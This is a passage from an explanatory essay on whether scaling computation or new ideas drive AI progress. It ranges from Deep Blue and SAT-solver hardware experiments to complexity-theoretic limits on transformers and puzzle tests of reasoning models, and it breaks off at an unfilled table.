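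AI researchers spent much of the next decade building expert systems that relied on stored knowledge, like the one for bacterial infections. The most ambitious project of this kind was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense as statements in logic. Its staff entered millions of statements over several decades without producing a general reasoner. Faster computers could not have solved Cyc's main problem, because its progress was limited by how fast people could enter knowledge by hand. Language models later learned much of the same common sense from text. This required replacing hand-written rules with learning, as well as the internet and a great deal of computing power.

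### Deep Blue

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. If each side always has 10 moves to choose from, looking six half-moves ahead means scoring a million positions. Well before Lighthill wrote, programs could reduce this number by dropping a move once they found one reply that refuted it, without looking at the other replies. If a program happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to score only about two thousand positions, so it can look roughly twice as far ahead for the same work. The timetable method whose work doubled only with every second lesson makes the same kind of saving.

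Each further half-move of search still multiplies the work, and much of the later progress came from faster chips. In the early 1980s a machine called Belle, built for speed, was beating programs that contained more chess knowledge. *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) calls one of Belle's victories perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search can make up for an apparent lack of knowledge, and adds that AI researchers were still reluctant to accept this conclusion. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. In 1997 Deep Blue, which used 480 custom chips to examine 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

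*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in Elo, the standard chess rating. A player with a 200-point lead scores about three points out of four. The combinatorial explosion therefore remained, and steady progress required exponentially more computation, which the chip industry supplied for decades. Lighthill had also overestimated how far ahead a program needed to search, because beating a champion takes much less search than solving the game.

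Deep Blue's success depended on more than speed. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for it. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) names half a dozen refinements of the search, such as storing the results for positions already examined. Deep Blue is probably the best historical example of scaling and incremental methods overcoming a limit without a new principle.

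### Old solvers on new computers

Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in chess strength. But programs improved during the same decades that computers got faster, so some of the effect attributed to computing power may have come from better programming. A better test is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this for satisfiability, or SAT, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a list of conditions, as in the timetable puzzle. The classic method from the early 1960s sets one variable, works out the consequences, and backs up when it hits a contradiction. It may hit the same contradiction thousands of times in different branches. In the late 1990s solvers began to use clause learning,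 which traces each contradiction to the few choices that caused it and adds a new condition forbidding that combination. For example, if putting physics and chemistry in the morning always leaves no room for biology, the solver never puts both there again, wherever it has placed the other lessons.

The researchers borrowed old computers from friends and colleagues and searched for solvers whose source code had often been lost. They ran the solvers on a 1999 Pentium III at 467 megahertz and a 2019 server with Intel Xeon processors. Each solver got the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. They left out solvers that use many processors at once, since the old machine could not run them properly.

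| Solver | Year | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Average of the old solvers | | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the new solvers | | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer solved more problems than old solvers on the new one, 94 to 80 on average and 106 to 93 for the best single solver. Both groups total 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. That seems fair for this set of problems, but they warn that it might not hold for others. The comparison may also have been a little unfair to the new solvers. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition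 but did worst of the three on the old machine, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

All six of these solvers already use clause learning, so the main contest measures only later refinements. A side experiment tested clause learning itself, using solvers of each generation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the same plain style. His version of the classic method solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning solver solved 31 and 98.

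Twenty years of hardware improvements therefore did nothing for the classic method in its plain form, much as the timetable arithmetic would suggest. But when a separate program simplified the problems first, Knuth's classic solver solved 45 of them instead of 4, more than clause learning solved on the old machine. That was still less than half as many as clause learning solved on the new one. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to a direct test of the definition of a conceptual breakthrough, because somebody went back and gave the old method more computing power.

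A comparable experiment in chess covers a shorter period. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2021 forum post, compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of the program Stockfish. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play equally well, while a good home computer had become only 8 times faster. That eightfold speed-up raised the old version's rating by 189 Elo points. The whole gap was 379 points on a list that rates many programs against each other, or 631 in Stockfish's games against itself, which exaggerate differences. Hardware thus explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress, and software explains the rest. The test used only very fast games.

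An earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang*, ran the opposite experiment by slowing the 2016 version of Stockfish to the speed of an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. It still played at Kasparov's level. So in hindsight, IBM needed a supercomputer in 1997 only because nobody had yet found the later refinements to chess software. But people might not have been able to find them in 1994, because some of the knowledge built into modern programs came from playing or analysing huge numbers of games on fast machines.

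### Go and image recognition

Chess methods did not carry over to Go. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, and no one could write a good formula for judging a Go position. In 1997 an astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go.

The first real advance in computer Go was a new idea, Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers introduced in 2006. It evaluates a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. It plays more of these trial games from the moves that have done well so far. Programs using it soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small board. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one.

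Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. With a chess-style search, that extra power would have let it look only about three half-moves further ahead, even with ideal pruning, because a Go player has around 250 moves to choose from. Computing power explains 49 percent of the variation in playing strength in Go, against 88 percent in chess, which is consistent with new methods having played a larger part in Go.

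AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. AlphaZero learned chess the same way, although Lighthill had reported that people did not consider learning programs applicable to chess. Most of the computation had moved from playing to training. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* notes that KataGo, a free program of the same type, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core with almost no search. Older programs can't match that even on large clusters. The commenter credits hardware that made neural networks practical, since the underlying algorithms were old.

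The same is true of image recognition, where the delay was much longer. A convolutional network slides the same small pattern detectors across an image, so it can recognise a cat in any corner. Researchers had such networks by 1982, and by 1989 they were training them with backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust every connection in a network. That year, Yann LeCun and colleagues used the combination to read handwritten digits on American mail, so a new idea and modest computers achieved part of what Lighthill had thought out of reach. But larger networks for photographs did not work, and most researchers lost interest.

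In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network now known as AlexNet in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. AlexNet was larger than earlier convolutional networks and had some useful refinements, but the main change was that it could train on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors made for video games.

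Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, blames the long delay largely on the chips. Ordinary processors handle instructions mostly one after another and often wait for data from memory, whereas neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Video games need the same thing, so graphics processors suit neural networks well. She compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with one a year later that did the same job with two cores and four graphics processors. She says less about data, but AlexNet would probably have failed on any hardware without its million photographs. AlexNet is therefore hard to call a breakthrough in the sense used here, because the breakthrough it relied on was already more than twenty years old and needed only computing power and data to work.

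### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a general rule from cases like these. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but later the system stops improving. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation through search and learning. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and explains it by the falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computing power will always rely on human knowledge, but within a few years far more computing power is available. He concludes that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, "and by a large margin".

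This argument generalizes from past cases to future ones, so it depends on how well the cases fit and how he chose them. Go fits best, since the program that learned without human games became stronger than the one that learned from them. Speech recognition also fits, because in a 1970s competition, statistical models that learned from recordings beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Chess fits less well, because Deep Blue's engineers also built in as much chess knowledge as they could.

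SAT is not on Sutton's list, and it makes an interesting test. It counts against anyone who thinks computing power is enough, because the classic method in Knuth's plain version got nothing from it. But it supports what Sutton actually wrote. Clause learning is a general method, with no knowledge of timetables or anything else, and it made far better use of the new computer than the method it replaced. (Grasp, which also learns clauses, gained only three problems, so the rule isn't perfect even here.)

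The choice of cases is a bigger worry. All four are well-known successes with a clear score, and Sutton picked them after they had succeeded. Katja Grace met a similar problem in 2013 when she compared hardware and software progress in chess, Go, SAT solving and other fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that she put the gains from algorithms at 50 to 100 percent of those from hardware. She warned that these figures were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's rule has kept winning but asks how wide a range of problems it holds for, which can't be settled from four cases.

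Lighthill's example is also a reason for caution. He too reasoned from about 25 years of evidence, but it supported the opposite conclusion, since general methods had failed and stored knowledge had worked. Sutton can explain this, because he says in his second step that knowledge helps at first. But that step also makes his rule hard to refute. If a system built on human knowledge is ahead today, he can say that general methods have not overtaken it yet.

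"The Bitter Lesson" argues that the ideas that last are those that keep improving as computing power grows. It does not show that AI needs no new ideas, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. Search and learning are families of methods, and people had to invent the particular methods that worked. Backpropagation, Monte Carlo tree search and clause learning all seem to meet the definition of a conceptual breakthrough, because no reasonable amount of computing power would have let earlier methods match them. The lesson is consistent with Sutton's current view that language models lack an important idea.

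A week after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the successes still relied on human ingenuity, applied in a different place. People designed convolutional networks to recognize an object as the same wherever it appears in an image. People also choose the training procedure and label the data, which he considers another way of building in knowledge. He adds that learning everything from data takes too much computation and energy. Moore's law was slowing, and a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

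Brooks is right about where the effort went, but he doesn't distinguish ingenuity that helps with only one task, such as a rule about phonemes for speech, from ingenuity that can help with almost any task, such as a better training procedure. Convolution, his own example, has also turned out to be partly dispensable. In 2020 Google researchers tested a transformer with hardly any built-in knowledge of images. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on hundreds of millions, which fits the pattern Sutton described. Brooks's complaint about cost has held up better, although companies have so far been willing to pay.

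### Ideas that waited for hardware

Hooker's essay offers another explanation of why some methods win. She calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used programming languages designed for logic, such as LISP, and several of the specialized AI computers of the 1980s also favored logic. These tools helped expert systems and made neural networks awkward to build. Graphics processors later happened to give neural networks the advantage.

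If she is right, the methods in Sutton's record succeeded partly because they happened to suit the chips of the day. She admits that this is hard to test, because nobody can rerun the 1980s with different chips. Her best recent example is the capsule network, an attempt to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that other networks use. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about chips built for transformers, which could hold back alternatives such as models that produce a whole text by gradually refining it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available,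 which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it.

This dependence runs in both directions, which undermines most attempts to divide the credit between hardware and software. In the SAT experiment, old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems, and new solvers on the new computer solved 191, a gain of 138. The new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41. The remaining 70, about half of the gain, appeared only when both were present. Hardware therefore gets credit for 27 problems if it is counted first and 97 if it is counted last, and the data give no reason to prefer either order. The overlap might be smaller if measured by running time instead of problems solved. But some overlap is likely wherever programmers write for the machines they expect to have, which is why the post on adapting chess programs to bigger computers treats that adaptation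 as a third cause of progress.

The past cases therefore can't be used to work out what share of progress generally comes from computing power and what share from ideas. They can show which of the two was missing at a particular time, though usually only after somebody had supplied it. Chess programs in 1973 mainly needed more computing power, and SAT solvers in 1990 needed a new idea. Researchers whose neural networks failed on photographs in 1990 couldn't have known whether they needed a new principle or a faster chip.

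## What theory proves about the limits of scale

Mathematicians can sometimes prove in advance that a method, or every possible method, must fail no matter how large the computer is. Several such results bear on machine reasoning, but most are narrower than they sound, and some depend on unproven conjectures.

### Undecidability and NP-hardness

Turing proved that no program can always predict correctly whether a given program will stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

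The proof rules out a program that answers correctly every time, but not one that answers correctly for nearly every program people write and gives no answer for the rest. Hilbert's tenth problem is similar. By 1970 mathematicians had proved that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. They have still settled many such equations, including the infinitely many covered by Fermat's Last Theorem.

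Undecidability limits people too if a program could in principle carry out their thinking. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that no program could, because mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. The usual reply is that his argument works only if mathematicians know the system is consistent, and they can be wrong about that. Nobody has shown a person reliably solving a whole class of undecidable problems, so undecidability is no reason to expect machines to fall short of human ability.

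NP-hardness concerns how many steps it takes to solve a problem. A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For example, a finished timetable is quick to check even if it was hard to find. A formal proof is also quick to check, so searching for a proof of limited length is another problem in NP. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, because a quick method for solving it would yield quick methods for solving all of them. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the hardest problems in NP have no quick method if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no quick way of finding them.

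Nearly all experts believe that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proved its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which says that some easily defined formulas cannot be computed efficiently with arithmetic operations. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that this does not settle P versus NP. The proven limits for ordinary logic circuits are very weak. Until that month, the best lower bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to the size of the input. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two outside researchers then found a slightly stronger bound, for deciding whether a list contains a duplicate, among the intermediate steps of a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication.

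Even a proof of P ≠ NP would concern only the worst cases. It would show that no method is quick on every possible timetable, but a method could still be quick on every timetable that a school has ever needed. SAT is NP-hard, yet the best solver in Fichte and colleagues' experiment solved nearly all of the problems it was given. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) calls the present "Optiland" because AI and other advances already provide most of the good consequences that P = NP would have.

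Theorems of this type are also a poor guide to problems of any particular size. The algorithms that refuted a stronger assumption about SAT in October 2026 are an extreme example. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm overtakes existing methods for general problems only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits.

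These results show that no machine can solve every problem, and Genewein and colleagues likewise warn that AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent. The results still leave open the possibility of a machine that reasons better than any person at every task people care about, because people have no known way around either limit.

### Tracking swaps in one pass

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, one after another, before it produces a token. A longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers. A model with 80 layers therefore has about 80 rounds of computation for each token it produces, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

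This limits a single pass to what TC⁰, a weak class of circuits, can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) recounts this result from the pair's earlier work. The number of layers in a TC⁰ circuit stays the same however long the input is, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates can compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which checks whether more than half of the inputs are 1.

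Suppose five objects stand in a row, and someone reads out a series of swaps and asks for the final order. With written steps, the solution looks like this:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Places 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Places 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| Places 1 and 4 | D C E B A |

Each line of the table depends only on the line above it and the next swap, so a model that writes out the table does the same small amount of work per line whether there are 4 swaps or 4,000.

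A model that must give the final order at once needs a shortcut. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs in one round, pairs into fours in the next, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 swaps and twenty about a million, but for any fixed number of rounds, some lists are too long. The task is difficult because the order of the swaps matters. By contrast, to work out whether a lamp is on after a million presses of its switch, a model only has to count the presses and check whether the total is even, which a TC⁰ circuit can do.

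The pairing shortcut means that, on paper, a deep model could handle any list of realistic length in one pass, but training may not find the shortcut. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, to combine between 8 and 128 rearrangements of five objects. It used only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. (With single swaps, a model could rule out half of the 120 possible orders by checking whether the number of swaps was odd or even.) Models that wrote the running result after every item solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased these notes before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, or 1 in 60. Models trained without notes solved short lists but failed on longer ones, though deeper models reached greater lengths before failing.

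Nobody has proved that one pass must fail here. A TC⁰ circuit could do the task if TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, but after the refutations of October 2026, the possibility that they are equal deserves more weight than it used to.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can do. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can track any system with a fixed set of states, including the five objects. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve quickly in the sense above. A transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, by writing t steps. Conversely, roughly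 t² + n² steps are enough for a Turing machine to imitate a transformer that writes t tokens about an input of n tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps it writes.

These theorems describe what a slightly idealised transformer could do with suitable weights, but they don't show that training will find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for so many passes would probably be impractical. Written steps also don't eliminate combinatorial explosion. If P ≠ NP, the hardest timetabling problems would still require a chain of steps whose length grows faster than any fixed power of the number of lessons.

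Real models do seem to depend on their chains of thought. He and colleagues erased them in open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and accuracy on the AIME and another set of competition problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, but shuffling the individual tokens was as bad as erasing the whole chain. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because nobody knows how many AIME problems a single pass could solve, and a model trained to use a chain may do badly without one simply because of that training. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that many written steps have hardly any effect, since a chain can contain a lot of padding and still include the information the model needs to answer.

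For forecasters, this is probably the clearest case of a limit that scaling the old procedure would not have removed. Making a one-pass model wider or training it on more text leaves the number of rounds unchanged, and adding layers only postpones the failure. Letting the model write out its steps, a change researchers made in 2022, removes the limit. TC⁰ therefore limits each token that today's reasoning models produce, but not the whole answer. The remaining obstacles are the computation the steps require and whether the steps are correct.

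### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun has argued since 2023 that long answers doom models that write one token after another. If each step is wrong with probability e, and one wrong step spoils the answer, then the probability that a chain of n steps is right is

(1 − e)^n

If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of error, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Scaling might lower the error rate, but unless it reaches zero, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail.

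A model can keep errors from accumulating by noticing and repairing them. If it errs on 1 percent of steps but repairs 99 percent of those errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves a lasting error, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

| Share of errors repaired (1% error rate) | 100 steps succeed | 1,000 steps succeed | 10,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
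| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Repair slows the exponential decline but doesn't end it. Each tenfold cut in the errors that remain allows chains ten times as long.

LeCun's calculation assumes that errors can't be corrected and that every step of every problem is equally risky. Suppose instead that a model makes no errors on nine problems out of ten, and errs on 10 percent of the steps in the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, but it completes 100 steps without an error on about 90 percent of the problems, rather than the 37 percent expected if every step were equally risky.

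The reply has a weakness too, because it assumes the model can recognise its own mistakes. If a tenth of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the model still has when it checks its work, it will never catch them. Even if it catches 99 percent of the others, the success rate over 1,000 steps drops from 90 percent to about 34 percent. Asking the model many times and taking the most common answer doesn't help with such errors, since most answers will share them. The model also has to fix the errors it finds without causing others, which the model Sutskever watched failed to do.

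In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann proved that engineers can build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts and taking majority votes. His proof requires each part to fail rarely enough and independently of the others. The failures of copies of one language model are probably far from independent.

An outside checker avoids much of this problem. If Lean rejects every invalid line of a proof and the model tries again until the line passes, an error rate of 1 percent adds about ten attempts over 1,000 lines. Invalid steps no longer accumulate, although a valid line can still fail to advance the proof, and Lean cannot check that the formal statement is the one the user had in mind. Legal arguments have no such checker, so LeCun's objection applies more strongly to them.

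The argument therefore depends on how often models err and what share of their errors they correct. Researchers can measure both, and nothing in the formula suggests that either has stopped improving.

### The impossibility argument of June 2026

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) argue in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* that no amount of training data or training time will give conventional machine learning the rigour of symbolic logic, even on syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion about three terms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Of the 256 forms of syllogism, 24 are valid. A system reasons at the symbolic level, by their standard, if it judges every valid form correctly and can construct a counterexample to every invalid one, including on inputs unlike its training data. Since more complex logic builds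 on syllogisms, they conclude that data-driven systems can't reach this level in logic generally.

Part of their case rests on the softmax, the operation that turns a language model's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The two premises above imply "all A are C" and, provided there are any As, the weaker "some A are C". A model that fills in the blank in "__ A are C" has to divide its probability between "all" and "some", so it can't give 100 percent to both. But the probability of a next word isn't the probability that a statement is correct. If a user asks about the two conclusions separately, the model can answer yes to each with near certainty, and it can also write down both.

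They also argue that training a network to go straight from premises to conclusion gives it conflicting targets. To recognise an object, a network has to fill in hidden parts, but in deduction it must not add anything to the premises. Their example is Euler Net, an image network that takes its premises as pictures of coloured circles. When the pictures contained only green circles, it could still answer that a blue circle contained a red one. They compare this defect to the way wording and plausibility sway language models' answers. Researchers have measured that tendency, but the measurements don't prove that training can't remove it.

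The experiments don't prove impossibility either. Euler Net scored 99.8 percent on its standard test but only 56 percent on randomly drawn circles. Repeated training on its own mistakes raised the second score to 97.8 percent, but twenty rounds are too few to show that the remaining errors can't be eliminated. The paper makes a better argument about unexpected inputs. It proposes training the network to reject pictures with half-drawn circles, but this creates new borderline cases, such as three-quarter circles, and the researchers see no end to the process.

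Dong and colleagues also gave GPT-5 all 256 forms of syllogism in four different wordings. It judged 98 to 100 percent correctly, or 90 to 93 percent if a correct explanation was also required. With random strings as terms, it judged every form correctly but explained 25 of them wrongly. Dong and colleagues say the system can't improve from there, because training stops once accuracy reaches 100 percent. This assumes that developers reward only the final answer. They could also reward explanations, or require a counterexample that a program can check. When explanations must also be correct, the best scores the paper reports are 47 percent for GPT-3.5, 82 percent for GPT-4o and 93 percent for GPT-5, which doesn't look much like a fixed limit.

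A model can break a syllogism into smaller steps, although the paper says that a syllogism takes a single step and that a chain of thought therefore helps only with longer arguments. Three terms divide the world into eight regions (inside or outside A, B and C), and each region is either empty or occupied, which gives 256 patterns, by coincidence the same as the number of forms. A model can write out the patterns and look for one in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that a transformer can carry out a procedure like this. A list of the 24 valid forms is even short enough to use in a single pass. So the transformer's design is not the obstacle. The open question is whether training produces a method that works for every wording, and the paper gives examples of failure but no proof.

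Dong and colleagues don't discuss proof checkers. If a model translates a syllogism into formal language and passes it to Lean or a SAT solver, mistakes can enter only through the translation. They could fairly answer that such a system is no longer purely data-driven. Their preferred alternative, Sphere Neural Networks, solves syllogisms without training data by trying to arrange spheres so that they satisfy the statements. But their conclusion would then apply only to purely data-driven systems, while most forecasts are about what AI can do by any means.

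A perfect score on a finite test doesn't guarantee a correct answer to every possible input. People don't always answer correctly either, and many get the harder syllogisms wrong.

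## Controlled tests of reasoning models

Theory can show what a model's design allows, but finding out what the model learned in training takes experiments. Researchers set problems whose difficulty they can adjust exactly, or change only the model's size or the computing power it may use, and see where the answers start to go wrong.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025. It used four puzzles because models may have seen the questions in ordinary mathematics tests during training, and because researchers cannot make such questions harder in small, even steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk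 roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and compared DeepSeek's R1, which was trained to reason, with its counterpart V3, which was not. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, both kinds scored zero, whatever the token budget.

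Two other results are harder to explain. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, but near the size at which they began to fail, they wrote shorter ones, even though most of their budget was unused. And when the prompt included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, and the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same size. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a sceptical article in Communications of the ACM, described the paper as further evidence that reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they were trained on.

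*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which the model Claude Opus largely wrote, objected the same month that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve such cases. They then limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs, but noted that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

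Lawsen also objected that the answers were too long. At about 10 tokens a move, a full solution for 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for firm numbers. But the program is a textbook exercise, so a model may have memorized it and still be unable to carry out its steps.

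Output length can't explain where the failures began. By Lawsen's own calculation, a solution for 12 disks fits in 64,000 tokens, but most models failed before nine. The 10-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, and the first wrong move usually came within the first hundred or so. Lawsen replies that models may stop early because they predict that the list will become too long, and he quotes one model's output to that effect. That might explain the shorter chains of thought, but not the wrong moves.

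In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They removed the obstacle of length by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without reaching the goal. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings are safe. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

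### Collapse or accumulation?

*A model of errors in transformers* (January 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi, which is that small random errors accumulate. The paper gave the disks random labels, so that a model couldn't recite a memorised solution, and asked for the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle. Accuracy again fell to almost nothing as the number of moves grew, but it followed the curve one would expect from accumulating errors.

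A constant error rate can easily look like a collapse, because each new disk doubles the number of moves. If a model gets 1 percent of its moves wrong, its chances are as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Some of Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. Shojaee and colleagues also made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, which removes chance, and it started failing with one fewer disk. This is weaker evidence against accumulating errors than they suggest, since the most probable token can still be wrong.

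If errors at different moves are mostly independent, majority votes should remove them, as von Neumann's proof about unreliable parts suggests. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate language model call, repeated the call until one answer led by several votes, and threw out answers that showed signs of confusion. Their system made over a million moves without an error, enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. But someone first had to divide the task into single moves, and few problems outside puzzles divide so neatly.

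Newer models can solve harder puzzles before they start to fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro still solved most kinds at level five or six, and Gemini 3 Pro did nearly as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between levels one and three on the puzzles with many constraints or steps. All the models reached their highest levels on the Tower of Hanoi and failed at lower levels on satisfiability problems and Rubik's Cube. Bubeck's claim that recent OpenAI models no longer have the problem Apple found may well be true of Apple's puzzles, but recent models still show the same pattern on other tests.

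### Failures that code removes

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) describes one such test, in which a model must uncover the next term of a hidden formula made of many terms. Each term has its own switch and three of twelve inputs, and it is on when the switch and all three inputs are on. The formula gives 1 if an odd number of terms are on and 0 otherwise. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 examples, and must name the next term's three inputs. To detect that term, it must first work out which known terms are on in each example and cancel their effect. These steps take no ingenuity, but one mistake gives the wrong result for that example. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

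They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both set to high reasoning effort, with and without the ability to write and run code.

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
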